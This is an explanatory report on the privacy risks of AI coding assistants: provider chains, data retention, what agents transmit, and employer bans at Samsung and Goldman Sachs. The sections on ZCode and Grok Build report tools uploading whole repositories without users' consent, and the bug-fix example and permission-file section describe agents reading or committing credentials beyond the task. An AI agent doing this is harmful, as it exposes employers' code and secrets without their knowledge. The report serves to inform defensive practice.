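# Can AI coding assistants be trusted with confidential code? Logging, retention and the risks for employers

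## What does it mean to trust a coding assistant with code?

An AI coding assistant is a tool that writes, explains or changes software using a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more of it. The simplest kind is a chat window where a developer pastes in code and asks a question. Editor completion suggests code in grey text ahead of the cursor as the developer types, and a keystroke accepts it. An agent takes on a whole task, such as fixing a bug, and opens files and runs commands until it has a result. Many products combine all of these. GitHub's *Copilot data residency in US + EU and FedRAMP compliance now available* (2026) lists chat, inline suggestions, an agent inside the editor, another that works in the cloud, a code reviewer and a command-line tool as features of Copilot.

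Most of this needs somebody else's computer, because the strongest models run on data-centre hardware and the companies that train them mostly don't release the model files. Claude Code, an agent made by the AI company Anthropic, runs on the developer's own machine and reads files there, but Anthropic's *Data usage* explains that it sends every prompt over the network to a model hosted elsewhere. Companies can run open-weight models, whose files anyone may download, on their own machines. *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (anoni.net community, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of findings by the security company Dragos, reports that the cheapest complete machine Dragos listed for this purpose cost $6,950, and that Dragos thought self-hosting made sense for most teams only for their most sensitive work.

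Here, a prompt means everything the model receives in one request, including files and command output that the developer never typed. The provider is the company whose service receives the prompt under a contract or terms of use. Retention is how long the provider keeps prompts and outputs after answering. Programmers use "secret" narrowly, to mean a password, access key or other credential that opens a system to whoever holds it. A workplace prompt can easily contain a secret alongside code that is merely confidential, and the two need different handling.

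### The companies behind one request

Suppose a developer at an insurance company asks Cursor, a code editor built around AI models, why the function that prices policies keeps crashing. The code goes first to servers that Cursor rents from Amazon Web Services (AWS), possibly through the network company Cloudflare. Cursor assembles the final prompt there and forwards it to a model host, a company that runs models on its own servers, often for other companies' products. Cursor's security page, *安全*, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the hosts, along with Fireworks, Baseten and Together, which run Cursor's own models.

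Cursor may send background or summarisation requests to OpenAI, Anthropic or Google regardless of which model the developer selected, unless the customer has put those companies' models on a block list. Eleven entries on Cursor's supplier list are labelled "sees code data". A single request is unlikely to reach all eleven, but a customer who wants to know where its code can go has to read the whole list. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recommends reading such lists, which he describes as a loose "view source" for a company's infrastructure.

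Some requests go through a router, a service that forwards them to one of many model hosts. Each host has its own policies on logging and training, as OpenRouter, the best-known router, tells its users. Dragos found that prompts sent this way often pass through more than one layer of forwarding before they reach the machine that runs the model, and that every layer receives the full prompt and the full answer. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects the prompt only between one company and the next, and each company that has to work on the text decrypts it.

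A cloud company usually owns the machines a coding assistant runs on, and it may also host the model. According to GitHub's documentation on model hosting, Copilot customers who choose one of Anthropic's Claude models may get their answers from AWS, Google Cloud or Anthropic.

The insurer normally has a contract only with the company that sold it the tool. A Copilot customer, for example, has an agreement with GitHub. GitHub has its own agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, which the customer relies on but is not a party to. Lawyers call a company that handles data on a customer's behalf a processor. If it passes that data to suppliers, they are called subprocessors.

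With some tools, customers can shorten the chain of companies that handle their code by bringing their own key, which means buying access from a model provider and entering the resulting credential in the tool. In Positron, a data-science editor, the customer then has the agreement with the model provider and pays it directly, according to Posit's *Privacy & terms*. In the Zed editor, prompts sent with the customer's key go straight to the model provider, and Zed neither processes nor stores them, according to its *Subprocessor List*. Bringing a key to Cursor does not remove Cursor from the chain, because it builds prompts on its own servers and the requests still pass through them. The customer can also lose a protection, because the no-storage agreements Cursor has negotiated with model hosts do not apply to these requests, according to Cursor's *Privacy and data*.

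A product's name does not reliably show which company is responsible. Amazon is the processor when customers use Claude through its Bedrock service, but Anthropic's *API and data retention* specifies that Anthropic is the processor for "Claude Platform on AWS". A product's owner can also change. In June 2026 Techzine reported that SpaceX, which had merged with xAI that February, was buying Cursor's maker for $60 billion. Customers who had vetted xAI as one of many outside suppliers now had to consider it as part of the prospective owner.

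### Four fears that people run together

The insurer's prompt might contain the pricing function and, a few lines further down, a database password. When the insurer's managers worry about "leaking code to the AI", they may mean that a company stores the prompt, that a person reads it, that someone trains a model on it, or that an outsider gets hold of it. Any one of these can happen without the others, though this needs some qualification for storage.

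Storage by itself is ordinary. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for its most capable models ("covered models") so that automated classifiers can scan for harmful use. It also commits never to train on retained data without the customer's express permission. The pricing function could be stored for a month and then deleted without any employee opening it.

If the developer agrees when Claude Code asks, after a session, whether Anthropic may look at the transcript, the tool uploads the conversation, including source code. It first removes credentials in formats it recognises, but a plain database password might well remain. People may then read the insurer's code, though Anthropic rules out training models on these transcripts.

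Training can also happen without anyone reading the code, since software can do all of the work. When Cursor's Privacy Mode setting is off, the company may store code and prompts and use them to train its models, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. The worry is that a later model will reproduce part of the function for someone else. Deleting the data only partly solves this. Cursor promises to remove a departing user's data within 30 days and leave it out of future training, but it does not immediately retrain models already trained on it.

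Prompts can also leak through theft, even if no one trains on them. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent nearly two million prompts to AI services. Each contained canary tokens, which are fake credentials and unique links whose use reveals that someone has read the prompt. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Moore (2026) reported break-ins at three providers. Some of the stolen prompts carried an instruction not to store them. Either the thieves copied those prompts as they passed through, or the hosts were storing prompts they had agreed not to store. The theft alone does not show which.

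The separation isn't perfect, because nobody can train on a prompt or read it later unless somebody stored it first, at least briefly. Business customers therefore often ask for zero data retention (ZDR), under which the provider does not store prompts and outputs after returning the answer, apart from stated exceptions. ZDR prevents most reading and training, but it protects much less against an intruder who is already inside the host and watching requests arrive.

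How much each fear matters depends on what is in the prompt. For the database password, theft is almost the only danger, but it is urgent. Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the attackers in the largest of the three breaches tried some of Dragos's planted keys within hours. The insurer can change a password more easily than its pricing method, which a competitor would still know after learning it from a leak or a model's answer. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, gives similar general advice in *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, saying that most AI tools involve some loss of privacy and that users should weigh the risk for the particular material.

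### Consumer and business accounts

The type of account often matters more than the tool in determining whether the provider may train on a prompt. A consumer account is a free or paid personal plan under terms written for individuals. A business account is a team, enterprise or API plan under commercial terms that an organisation has agreed to. An API is the connection through which software, rather than a person, calls the model.

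Claude Code runs under both consumer and commercial terms. Anthropic trains on sessions from its Free, Pro and Max plans if the user has left the relevant setting on, and its *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* states that this includes coding sessions. Under its commercial terms, Anthropic does not train on code or prompts unless the customer chooses to provide them. So a developer who signs in at work with a personal Max subscription sends the employer's code under consumer terms, even if the laptop and model are the same as those of a colleague on commercial terms. Pro and Max are paid plans, so paying for a subscription does not in itself put the code under commercial terms.

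A Copilot user's plan can determine which company runs the model. GitHub serves inline suggestions from Microsoft's Azure cloud for Business and Enterprise users, and from Fireworks for Free and Student users.

Business customers also get contractual protections that individuals don't. Cursor's data processing agreement sets out the company's duties when it handles personal data for a customer. It does not cover individual plans, which fall under the general privacy policy instead. OpenRouter signs such an agreement only with enterprise customers, though its help pages offer others a copy to read. More importantly, an employer is not a party to an employee's personal account. It cannot choose the settings and may never learn that the account exists.

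Paying for a business plan does not guarantee privacy. Anthropic's zero data retention (ZDR) arrangements exclude the ordinary chat products it sells to teams and enterprises, as well as every consumer plan. API customers have to ask for ZDR, and Anthropic enables it one organisation at a time. Even a free Cursor account lets the user switch on Privacy Mode. For Cursor teams, the mode is on by default and an administrator can stop members from turning it off.

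### A promise, some evidence and a remedy

An employer has reason to trust this chain of companies if it has a clear promise about what they will do with a prompt, some evidence that they keep it, and a remedy if they don't. Suppliers have offered promises much more readily than evidence or remedies.

Promises of zero data retention (ZDR) need careful reading because providers define the term differently. Under Anthropic's original ZDR arrangement, the company stores no prompts or responses "at rest", meaning on disk, once it has returned the answer. It makes exceptions for legal obligations and for combating misuse, and it keeps the results of its safety classifiers in any case. OpenRouter's documentation uses a looser definition, "no routine storage after processing". The definition in OpenRouter's contract, the *Data Processing Agreement*, covers what OpenRouter itself stores. Its help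 pages also assure customers that the underlying model providers store nothing, but that depends on companies OpenRouter does not run.

Customers tend to treat a promise not to retain data as evidence that the data isn't retained. In its *Cursor* guidance, Defra, Britain's environment department, tells its developers that Cursor's zero data retention (ZDR) agreements with model hosts ensure that no one stores their data beyond immediate processing. The agreements oblige hosts not to store the data, but they don't show that the hosts comply. Cursor itself also points out an exception that lets hosts keep prompts that trigger their abuse detectors.

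Better evidence exists, but its quality varies. Cursor has a SOC 2 Type II report, for which an outside auditor checks that a company's security controls operated over a period of time, and it commits to at least one independent penetration test a year. These checks cover only Cursor, and the insurer's prompt also goes to other companies. Canary tokens, which are bait placed in prompts, test directly whether prompts leak. After Dragos reported its results, OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints (each one provider's entry point for one model), according to its *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). OpenRouter cut some of these endpoints as a precaution, so 125 is not a count of broken promises. The test also misses any thief who copies a prompt without touching the bait. Still, none of the three breached hosts knew of the intrusion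 until Dragos told them, so even a host's sincere assurance that nothing has gone wrong is weak evidence.

OpenRouter notified every customer who might have been affected. That may be enough for passwords and other secrets, which a customer who hears in time can replace, but nobody can undo a leak of source code. The insurer would be left with a legal claim, and would normally have to start with the company it has a contract with, even if the failure happened at a host it never chose and perhaps had never heard of. If the developer was using a personal account, the insurer has no such contract.

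## What leaves the developer's machine?

Before the insurer could make any claim against its suppliers, it would have to know what they had received. The developer typed one sentence about a crashing function, but the tool sent far more, almost none of which the developer had chosen.

### How a tool builds a request

A language model works only from the text in the request, so software on the developer's machine has to select the code the model is likely to need. Microsoft (2025) describes this process for Copilot's chat. An editor extension collects relevant functions and snippets from the project, then decides how much of them to include, since Copilot's limits usually prevent it from sending an entire large codebase. The extension combines the developer's message, the selected code and some metadata, such as its version number, into one structured message and encrypts it for transmission.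 At some companies, the message then passes through the employer's proxy, a server that inspects outgoing traffic.

Editor completion sends requests while the developer types, and it relies heavily on the lines around the cursor. These requests can also include code from other open files. GitHub has advised developers viewing a file of business logic to open its unit tests as well, because Copilot will then use both to build the prompt. Chat tools and agents can also search the repository, which is the folder holding a project's code and its change history, and include whatever matches.

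Agents also send the model the output of the commands they run. Many read an instruction file at the start of every session, such as CLAUDE.md for Claude Code, where teams write down their conventions. *The New .env*, from the security company Radware, warns that a password in that file is sent to the model every session.

An agent sends many requests for one task. The model can't open a file itself, so it replies with a tool call, a structured instruction for the software on the laptop to open the file or run a command. The software does this and sends back the result. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* reproduces one of these requests, which lists the standing instructions to the model, the user's question, and the model's earlier reply with its tool calls. The software resends this growing list of messages each time, so later requests include anything that entered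 the conversation early.

### One bug fix, item by item

In an invented but ordinary session, the insurer's developer gives the job to an agent and types, "The premium calculation crashes for some older customers. Please fix it."

1. The first request carries the tool's standing instructions, a description of each tool the model may call, the project's instruction file, a few facts about the machine (its operating system, the name of the folder) and the developer's eleven words.
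2. The model calls for a search on "premium". The second request adds the name of every file that contains the word, with the matching lines.
3. Next the agent opens the pricing file, and the third request adds all of it. The insurer's pricing method has now left the building.
4. The agent runs the tests, which fail. The fourth request adds the error output, including folder paths and the internal name of the database server.
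5. Because the error mentions the database, the agent opens the configuration file. The fifth request adds the database's address, user name and password, plus a key for a payment service that has nothing to do with the bug.
6. The agent edits the function and the tests pass. The sixth request adds the edit and the test results.

The agent may not have needed the configuration file to fix the bug, but the password in it goes out in the fifth and sixth requests. It will also go out with every later request until the session ends or the tool trims the conversation.

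If the developer had pasted the function into a chat window, the pricing method would still have left the machine, but the password would not. Pasting can also expose secrets by accident. *Your secrets are leaking to AI coding agents*, by the code-analysis company Sonar, gives the example of a developer who pastes in a failing API call, including its key, to ask why it fails. Developers can at least read text before they paste it, but with an agent they would have to follow every file it opens, and avoiding that work is much of the reason for using one.

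Agents can also reach many secrets on a developer's machine. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* draws on data from Shai-Hulud 2, an attack that spread through software packages and stole credentials from the machines that installed them. The company, which sells tools for finding exposed credentials, counted 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places on 6,943 compromised machines. Each secret appeared in nearly nine places on average, so a rule that keeps an agent out of one file may leave the same password readable in another.

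### An inspection of Copilot's traffic

A vendor's documentation describes what a tool is meant to send. In *I put GitHub Copilot Behind a MITM Proxy. Here's What I found*, Rafael (2026), an engineer who writes the Lighthouse AI newsletter, looked at what Copilot really sent, partly because his monthly credits kept running out early. He ran a free program called mitmproxy on his own computer and changed two settings in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, so that it sent its traffic through mitmproxy and did not require valid certificates. The editor then encrypted its requests to mitmproxy, which decrypted them, displayed them, and encrypted them again for the real server. After watching the traffic, he checked his reading of it against VS Code's published source code.

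His most worrying finding concerned the grey suggestions that appear as a developer types. The requests that generate them could include recent edits to files other than the one on screen, such as .env, where many projects keep passwords and keys. A developer who changes a password in .env and goes back to writing code might therefore send it with the next request, without opening a chat.

Rafael also found a database of previous prompts and responses on his machine. A Copilot feature called Chronicle uses it, and he watched the model query it through tool calls. Text from one session can therefore leave the laptop again during a later one.

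This test covered one person's setup, so it can't show how often text from .env files leaves the machine or whether an employer's settings would have stopped it. An employer could run the same test on its own configuration in an afternoon.

Some traffic goes directly to other websites instead of the AI company. McCanna examined Claude Code the same way in *Inspecting Claude Code’s Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* and found that it fetches web pages directly from the developer's machine. The website's owner can see which page the agent requested and from which network.

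### Repository indexing

Searching for a word works badly when the developer and the code use different words. A search for "premium" will miss a function called "rate_lookup". Many tools therefore build an index. They cut the code into pieces, often about the size of a function, and a separate model turns each piece into a vector, a long list of numbers. Pieces with similar meanings get similar numbers. The tool also turns the developer's question into a vector and picks the pieces of code whose vectors are closest to the question's.

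A tool can do all of this on the laptop, but Cursor does much of it on its servers. According to Cursor's security page in 2025, the editor computes a fingerprint of every file so that it uploads only those that have changed. The servers split the code into pieces, compute the vectors and discard the text. They keep the vectors, with disguised file paths and line numbers. When the developer asks a question, the server finds the relevant pieces and sends their locations to the editor, which reads those lines from the laptop and uploads them with the prompt.

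Under this design, the assistant sends the whole project, apart from any excluded files, off the machine once to build the index. It then sends the relevant pieces again with each question. Code the developer never asks about therefore leaves the machine too.

Someone who steals the stored vectors can sometimes recover the original text, because turning text into vectors does not encrypt it. Morris and colleagues showed this for ordinary prose in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (2023). Their program guessed a text, computed its vector, compared that with the stolen one and corrected the guess, repeatedly. It exactly recovered 92% of passages that were only 32 tokens long (roughly two dozen words), and the attacker had to be able to run the same vector-making model. Pieces of code are usually longer. Cursor has argued that this makes the attack difficult against its index,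 but accepts that an intruder in its vector database could learn something about customers' code.

### The ZCode uploads

"Indexing" can also mean packaging an entire project for upload. Z.ai, a Beijing company formerly called Zhipu, makes the GLM models and a coding tool called ZCode. *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that in September 2026 a Chinese developer who writes as Ferstar noticed unusual disk use on his computer and traced it to ZCode's background processes. ZCode had been packaging his whole project to send to Alibaba's cloud storage.

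*Z.ai ZCode is open source now, minus its commit history* (Stan, 2026) gives the fullest account of what he found. One encrypted archive of a commercial project was 313 megabytes and held 42,411 files. Most of it was data from Git, the system that records changes to code, and that data included the project's complete history. ZCode prepared such archives before each user prompt and when it updated Repo Wiki, a feature that generated wiki pages about the project.

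The history is more sensitive than the current files. It still contains any password that someone saved by mistake and then deleted, along with abandoned work and internal server names (Stan, 2026, *Only Z.ai can open the code Z.ai uploaded*).

This archive never left Ferstar's machine, though much of the coverage gave the impression that Z.ai had received it. ZCode's log recorded 564 failed attempts to upload it. A much smaller archive did get through, containing 538 files from a repository that was already public. So Ferstar showed that ZCode kept trying to send commercial code and that its uploads could succeed, but he didn't show that any of his confidential code arrived. Evidence from other users is thin. The blogger Feng Ruohang wrote that he had seen at least three files uploaded. The company Chengming Technology reported the loss of six projects, with database passwords and employees'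 personal details, but then withdrew the complaint, citing "wrong evidence".

Users had little chance of finding this out themselves. ZCode encrypted each archive so that only Z.ai could decrypt it, and Ferstar couldn't open the copy on his own disk. The upload feature was on by default. The switches in ZCode's interface didn't stop the uploads, according to Tokenstead's *ZCode uploads your git history; Z.ai holds the only key*. Smith, citing Reuters, adds that the privacy policy didn't mention the uploads.

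Z.ai apologised on 18 September, the day Ferstar published, and told users it had fixed the problem. It said the uploads came from its indexing feature, which also let users return to earlier versions of their work, and that generating a wiki page in the cloud could trigger an upload. As Stan observes, Z.ai was describing a feature that somebody built, not a fault.

Three days later the company also removed Repo Wiki, disabled the code that made and uploaded the archives, and published ZCode's source. It brought in two outside bodies. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which has ties to China's industry ministry, found the cloud storage empty, and the security firm NSFOCUS reported that the storage no longer existed. Z.ai said it had never trained on the data. TechNode's *Zhipu says ZCode removed repository-upload paths after data controversy* (2026) reported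 that by 24 September the company was describing its security overhaul as complete.

Ferstar confirmed that the upload code was gone. He also found that the published source came with only two recorded changes, so outsiders can't trace when Z.ai added the uploads or how they developed. The assessors found the storage empty, but someone could have copied the archives before they checked.

xAI's coding agent, Grok Build, has done this too. Sonar recounts how a researcher caught it uploading entire repositories to cloud storage. The researcher had planted a fake database password in a .env file and found it, word for word, in the outgoing traffic. This is stronger evidence than in Z.ai's case that confidential data leaves the machine, which is what matters most to the insurer.

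### Telemetry and records on the laptop

Coding tools also send telemetry, or data about their own operation, which is mostly harmless but varies by channel. In November 2025 Claude Code sent usage measurements, such as response times, to a service called Statsig, and Anthropic stated that these contained no code or file paths. Error reports went to another service, Sentry, and Anthropic gave no such assurance about them in its documentation. If the developer typed the command for reporting a bug, the tool sent Anthropic the full conversation, including code. All three channels were off by default for customers who used Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or Google's Vertex, but customers who connected directly to Anthropic had to switch them off themselves.

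The tool also keeps records on the laptop. At that time, Claude Code could store sessions there for up to 30 days so that the developer could resume them, and the developer could change that period. A provider's agreement not to keep prompts does not affect these files. In the insurer's case, the session record would hold the pricing function, the database password and the payment key together in a place the developer rarely looks. Malware could steal the record, or the developer could publish it by accident.

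### Passwords in Claude Code's permission file

Accidental publication has already happened on a large scale. Before Claude Code runs a command, it asks for permission, and the developer can answer "Yes, and don't ask again". The tool then saves the exact command in settings.local.json, a file in the project's folder. In an example from KIberblick's *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (2026), a developer asks for a quick look at a test database, and Claude proposes a command that includes the password from the configuration file, since the command won't work without it. If the developer chooses "Yes, and don't ask again", the password is saved in the permission file as plain text.

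The security company Apiiro published a study of these files on 5 November 2026. It found 104,185 copies in public GitHub repositories, and 1,122 of them contained real secrets, according to IT Post's *「次から聞かないで」で鍵まで保存。Claude Codeの設定ファイルから秘密情報2,539件、Apiiroが公表* (2026). Those files held 1,379 secrets. Apiiro found more in older versions of projects, in shared settings files and in chat transcripts that developers had published with their code. That brought the total to 2,539 secrets in 1,994 repositories, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Code's “Don't Ask Again” File Exposes Passwords and Keys* (2026). Apiiro did not try to log in with any of them, so nobody knows how many still worked.

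About one file in 93 contained a secret, but the rate rose with file size, from fewer than one in 500 among files under 500 bytes to one in ten among those over 8 kilobytes. The file grows each time the developer clicks "don't ask again", so the people who rely on the agent most are the most likely to have a password in it. The exposed material belonged to 63 organisations as well as to individuals, and included the owner's password for a database of medical records, according to IT之家's *官方正在修复：Claude Code被爆把密码写进项目文件，GitHub上发现2539个真实凭据* (2026).

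Git was supposed to skip this file, but Claude Code relies on an ignore list that is stored on the developer's computer and isn't copied with the project. The file may therefore be unprotected in a copy of the project on a second computer, or in a folder that only later becomes a Git repository. Apiiro also found that Claude Code sometimes added the file to the repository without asking. Deleting the file afterwards may not help, because anyone who has already copied the repository still has the password.

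Users warned Anthropic about the file in bug reports in August 2025, but the reports closed automatically after 60 days without activity. A developer writing for ironPeak described finding database passwords and API keys in his own project's history, all from commands he had approved after a half-second glance. In April 2026 the security company Lakera examined roughly 46,500 packages on npm, a public registry from which programmers download ready-made code. TechTalks' *Claude Code is leaking API keys into public package registries* (2026) reported that 428 of the packages contained the permission file, and that about one file in 13 held live credentials. That rate is far higher than Apiiro's, though the two companies searched different places and may have counted differently.

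The cause seems to be the way Claude Code stores permissions rather than any one model, since Apiiro reproduced the problem with several recent models. Of the 16 coding agents it examined, only Claude Code saved the full command by default. The developers published the passwords themselves, mostly without knowing it. No provider's server leaked them, so even the strictest no-storage contract would have made no difference.

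Boris Cherny, of the Claude Code team, replied on the forum Hacker News on 7 November that the file was never meant to go into a shared repository. He recommended that users run a secret scanner over their projects and said the team was considering building one into Claude Code.

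## How much confidential code do employees submit, and how have employers responded?

Most of the developers whose passwords ended up on GitHub did not know that Claude Code had saved them. In the best-known workplace case, employees of Samsung Electronics, the South Korean maker of phones and memory chips, pasted confidential material into OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT themselves. This happened in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT was released.

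### Three submissions at Samsung

Samsung had blocked ChatGPT at its workplaces for fear of leaks. On 11 March it lifted the block for its chip division and sent staff a notice telling them to be careful and not to enter private information. Less than 20 days later, it had found three cases of employees submitting company information, according to Jeong (2023) in the magazine Economist Korea (*Concerns turned into reality... As soon as Samsung Electronics unlocks ChatGPT*).

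- One employee hit an error in a program that downloaded measurement data about chip-making equipment. The employee pasted in all of the faulty source code and asked for a fix.
- Another pasted in a program for identifying defective equipment and yield (the share of chips that work), and asked ChatGPT to optimise it.
- The third recorded a meeting on a phone, turned the recording into text with an app from the Korean company Naver, and gave ChatGPT the text to write up as minutes.

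Samsung responded by limiting each question to 1,024 bytes, roughly 1,000 characters of code or perhaps 30 lines. Employees could not paste in a whole program at once, but they could still paste one in pieces, and a database password would easily fit within the limit.

Samsung declined to confirm the incidents to Jeong, but it later told staff in a memo that engineers had accidentally leaked source code by uploading it to ChatGPT. Bloomberg saw the memo and described it in a report carried by Carrier Management (2023). The report dates the leak to April, but Jeong's article appeared on 30 March, so either there was another upload or one of the dates is wrong.

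In a memo, Samsung barred generative AI tools, including Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing, from company computers, tablets and phones and from its internal networks. It could only ask employees to keep company information out of the tools on their own devices, but it warned that anyone who broke the rules might be fired. Samsung said it was acting because the data is stored on outside servers, where it is hard to retrieve or delete, and might be disclosed to other users.

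Samsung was right to worry about deletion, because OpenAI told users in its guide that it could not delete specific prompts, according to Dark Reading's *Samsung Engineers Feed Sensitive Data to ChatGPT, Sparking Workplace AI Warnings*. Samsung also feared that its code would be disclosed to other users, but nobody has shown that the code reached anyone outside OpenAI.

Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained a model on the code either, although much of the coverage assumed it had. Jeong wrote that the code had become training data, and Dark Reading cited a security executive who believed that anything a user shares becomes part of the next model. According to Gizmodo's *Oops*, OpenAI's position was that it *may* use such data. Even if OpenAI did train a model on the code, that model wouldn't necessarily reproduce it for other users.

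Kim (2023) reported in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools* that Samsung sent the memo announcing the ban to its Device eXperience (DX) division, which makes phones and appliances. The chip division, where the leaks occurred, sharply limited its use of the tools but did not ban them entirely.

### What Samsung allows now

Samsung described the ban as temporary, until it could provide a secure way to use the tools, but it lasted just over three years. *Samsung Electronics to introduce ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude in operations* (Nam, 2026) reports that Samsung encouraged staff to use its in-house AI platform, Gauss, and restricted outside services until 12 June 2026, when the DX division gave employees access to ChatGPT, Gemini Enterprise and Claude. Gauss remains in use because it connects to Samsung's internal systems.

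The chip division did not yet have a firm date. Ten days later, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all DX staff worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. That includes chip employees in Korea, whose division had the 2023 leaks, but not those abroad. The tools are to run within Samsung's existing security policies, as Lee (2026) also reported in *OpenAI lands Samsung as major ChatGPT Enterprise customer*.

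Prompts still go to outside servers, so Samsung's original objection remains. The main difference is that Samsung can now buy a business account with data controls. In May 2023, OpenAI was still working on a version of ChatGPT that offered this, according to *Apple clamps down on employees using ChatGPT* (Gordon, 2023).

Samsung said the change would give employees more choice of tools and speed up its adoption of AI. Its executive chairman had called for wider use of outside services. A company with a great deal to lose has decided that business terms are good enough, but its decision doesn't show that the services had become safe or that providers keep those terms.

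### Amazon, Apple and JPMorgan

Other large employers warned staff about AI tools, restricted them or banned them before Samsung's ban or within weeks of it. Amazon warned employees in January 2023 not to upload confidential information to chatbots, according to Gordon (2023), in *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots*. JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America and Citigroup banned or restricted ChatGPT in February. In May the Wall Street Journal reported that Apple was restricting such tools for some workers. Apple also asked employees not to use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant.

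JPMorgan no longer has a general ban. By June 2025 it was offering its workers internal AI tools, according to Fortune (2025). State of AI's *Goldman Sachs Is Pulling Claude Code From Its Bankers and Traders* (2026) mentions that a year later the bank had a list of approved tools for its Hong Kong staff and removed Claude from it.

Apple's position is less clear. In late 2026 State of AI carried a story about Apple limiting how much its employees could spend on AI, so Apple evidently lets at least some of them use it. It is unclear whether Apple's request about Copilot still applies, or whether Amazon's warning still stands in its original form. A company can easily approve some services and still forbid employees to upload confidential material to others.

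### Goldman Sachs and the coding agents

The most recent restriction is narrower and concerns coding tools specifically. Bloomberg reported on 2 November 2026 that Goldman Sachs had updated its guidance in October to limit Claude Code and GitHub's AI tools to its engineers. Most traders and bankers lost access, though "strats", who work across trading, quantitative research and software engineering, kept it.

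The traders had been using the tools to monitor clients' trading flows, model market moves and positions, and produce text and graphics. As recently as July, Goldman's chief information officer, Marco Argenti, had praised non-technical staff for building tools this way and passing them to engineers to improve.

Goldman acted after reviewing productivity and risk concerns, according to State of AI, which does not link the decision to a leak or other incident. KIberblick's *Goldman Sachs* (2026) calls the bank's reasoning thin and attributes the problem more to rules and training.

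There is still a reasonable case for the rule. A coding agent typically has the same access as its user, so on a trader's machine it may be able to read client information. A trader's quick script may also skip the review and testing that an engineer's code usually goes through before it reaches anything important. Goldman has not said publicly how much the risk of leaks and the risk of bad code each counted in its decision.

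The rule doesn't look like general distrust of Anthropic. Goldman said earlier in 2026 that Anthropic's engineers had spent six months at the bank helping to build agents for trade accounting and client onboarding. Goldman's own engineering teams run those agents. Staff across the bank can also still use its in-house assistant, which uses models from several companies. Goldman's bankers in Hong Kong had already lost access to Claude in April, but that followed from a strict reading of the bank's contract with Anthropic.

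### How often employees submit confidential material

Samsung's three cases don't show how often employees submit confidential code, because outsiders don't know how many people in the chip division used ChatGPT during those weeks, or how many of them pasted in code that Samsung never noticed.

According to Gizmodo, Cyberhaven, a company that sells software for tracking where corporate data goes, reported in early 2023 that 3.1% of its "customers who used the AI" had at some point submitted confidential company data to ChatGPT. Cyberhaven's customers are companies, and Dark Reading describes the study as covering workers at those companies, so the figure is presumably a share of workers. Whether it is a share of all workers or only of those who used ChatGPT makes a large difference. If one worker in ten used ChatGPT, 3.1% of all workers would be nearly a third of the users.

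Cyberhaven also estimated that a company with 100,000 employees could be sending confidential data to OpenAI hundreds of times a week. At that rate, an insurer with 2,000 staff could be sending it about four to twenty times a week. The estimate covers every kind of confidential material, so it doesn't show how often employees send source code. Dark Reading's examples from the study include an executive's strategy document and a patient's diagnosis.

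Figures like these need caution because the companies that publish them sell monitoring software. They also decide what counts as confidential, and a broader definition gives a larger number. Their samples consist of employers that bought the software, who may have had worse problems than average or may have been more careful. The software also misses anything employees do on personal laptops, which would make the number too low. It's hard to say whether the figures are too high or too low overall.

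The bigger problem with the Cyberhaven figure is that it dates from a time when people mostly pasted text into a chat window. A count of pastes would have missed the insurer's bug fix, which an agent handled. OpenAI says that more than five million people now use Codex every week, for coding and other work. At a company that has approved an agent, developers submit source code in practically every session, so it is more useful to ask how often they send secrets with it and whose account they use.

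Apiiro's study of Claude Code's permission files gives some indirect evidence from 2026 about secrets. These files record only commands that a developer has permanently approved. Claude normally writes those commands, so a password saved in one of the files had probably already passed through the model. Apiiro's rate of about one file in 93 can't be converted into a share of employees or sessions, because the files leave out all other commands and came from public repositories, many of which presumably belong to hobbyists. Apiiro is also a security vendor, but outsiders can more easily repeat its search of public files than a count from private customer data.

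Use of personal accounts is harder to measure. An employer can see from its network that a laptop is connecting to Anthropic, but unless it decrypts the traffic, it may not be able to tell a company subscription from a personal one. Employers could ask employees directly, but those who could be dismissed for using a personal account have good reason to deny it. Samsung surveyed its staff about AI tools in April 2023, and the result it released was that 65% of respondents thought the services posed a security risk. That figure doesn't show how many of them used the services, or from which accounts.

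### Do bans work?

Samsung's experience in March 2023 is decent evidence for a ban. The company first warned employees, but at least three submitted confidential material within 20 days. They seem to have been trying to get their work done, not to harm Samsung. A block on company machines would probably have stopped such leaks, since employees would have had to bypass it deliberately.

The usual objection to bans is that people get around them. Michael Rinehart of the data-security company Securiti told Dark Reading in 2023 that bans were unlikely to work, because people may circumvent a block on a tool that is useful enough, and that employers would do better to offer a secure way to use it. Rinehart works in the security business and offered no measurements to support his opinion. It is plausible that employees would get around the bans, because Samsung could not physically block the tools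 on personal devices and, according to KIberblick, Goldman's affected teams have no internal replacement for now. But neither case comes with evidence that employees moved to personal accounts.

The objection is also likely to be weaker for agents than for chat. Anyone can retype a function on their own phone or photograph it, but to use a personal agent on a large project, a developer has to install the agent on the work machine or copy the project to another one. An employer has some chance of preventing or noticing either.

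The value of a ban depends largely on what employees would use without it. In March 2023, Samsung's employees would have used ChatGPT without the business controls that OpenAI was still developing, so blocking it removed a real risk, at some loss of convenience. Today the insurer can buy business accounts. Suppose it bans assistants instead, and nine developers in ten comply while the tenth uses a personal subscription with training switched on. Far less code leaves the company, but the code that does leave has less protection than it would under a business account, and the insurer doesn't know about it. Whether that is better than having all ten on a business account depends on how well the provider keeps its promises and on how many developers would break the rule, which nobody has estimated well.

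Opponents of bans also point out that many companies already keep their code with an outside host such as GitHub. If the insurer's repository is on GitHub, sending code from it to GitHub Copilot exposes that code to fewer new parties than sending it to a company the insurer has never dealt with.

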